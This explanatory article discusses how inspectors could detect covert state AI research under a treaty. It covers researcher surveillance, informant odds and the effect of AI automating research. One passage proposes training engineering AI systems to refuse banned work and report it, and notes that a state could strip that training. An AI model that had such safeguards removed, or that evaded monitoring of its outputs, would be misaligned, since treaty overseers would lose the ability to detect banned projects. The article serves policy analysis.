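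Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months and usually hundreds of staff, so an observer can look for either the chips or the staff. A small team working on better training methods may leave no sign in satellite images or power records. The only evidence might be the researchers themselves, who would be too few to show up in a count of papers. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort, but are much less sure it would notice a few researchers using ordinary hardware.

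### When AI systems do the research

Scher writes that the leading AI companies are also trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, which would reduce the number of people they need. People are still important to the research, but he expects their role to shrink substantially within several years. He thinks AI systems would probably be doing a large share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty came into force. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI systems automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

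Automation need not shrink a project's staff, since a state could use the extra labour to do more research. But a smaller staff would make a covert project much harder to detect. If 100 recruits could do the work of the 300 in the invented example, the excess of silent researchers would fall from 5.6 standard deviations to 1.9 when 20% of other researchers are silent, and from 1.6 to 0.5 when 70% are. If one recruit in a thousand would inform, the chance of at least one informant would fall from 26% to about 10%.

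Scher thinks that once AI systems can do the research, only compute will be necessary. Analysts would then learn little from watching researchers and would have to rely more on finding the chips. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as leaders, overseers, and staff who build and maintain data centres. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering to refuse banned work and report it. A state could remove that training, but whoever removed it might talk.

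Automation could make known companies easier to supervise. Scher points out that reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. But inspectors could monitor AI systems this way only on chips they had found and could access.

### Who else would be watched

Most of the people under observation would be hiding nothing. If all 300 recruits were on a list of 5,000 researchers, 94% of the people on it would be outside the project. On a list of 70,000 conference attendees, the share would be 99.6%. A longer list might include recruits that a shorter one missed, but it would put thousands more people under scrutiny.

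Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use some of his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. He sees little such danger in whistleblower programmes, which do not require officials to watch anyone.

The risk is greater where a state already controls its researchers, as China does by restricting their travel. A treaty that required every government to track its AI researchers would give such controls an international justification. Researchers who disliked being on the list might move to less sensitive subjects or stop publishing. Covert recruits would then be harder to pick out, because more researchers would be going quiet for ordinary reasons.

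To limit the harm, the draft treaty would keep as much personal information as possible out of its reports. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions and verify only projects that use thousands of chips for months. This threshold would spare most academics, but it would also exempt the small research teams that are hardest to find with satellites and power records.
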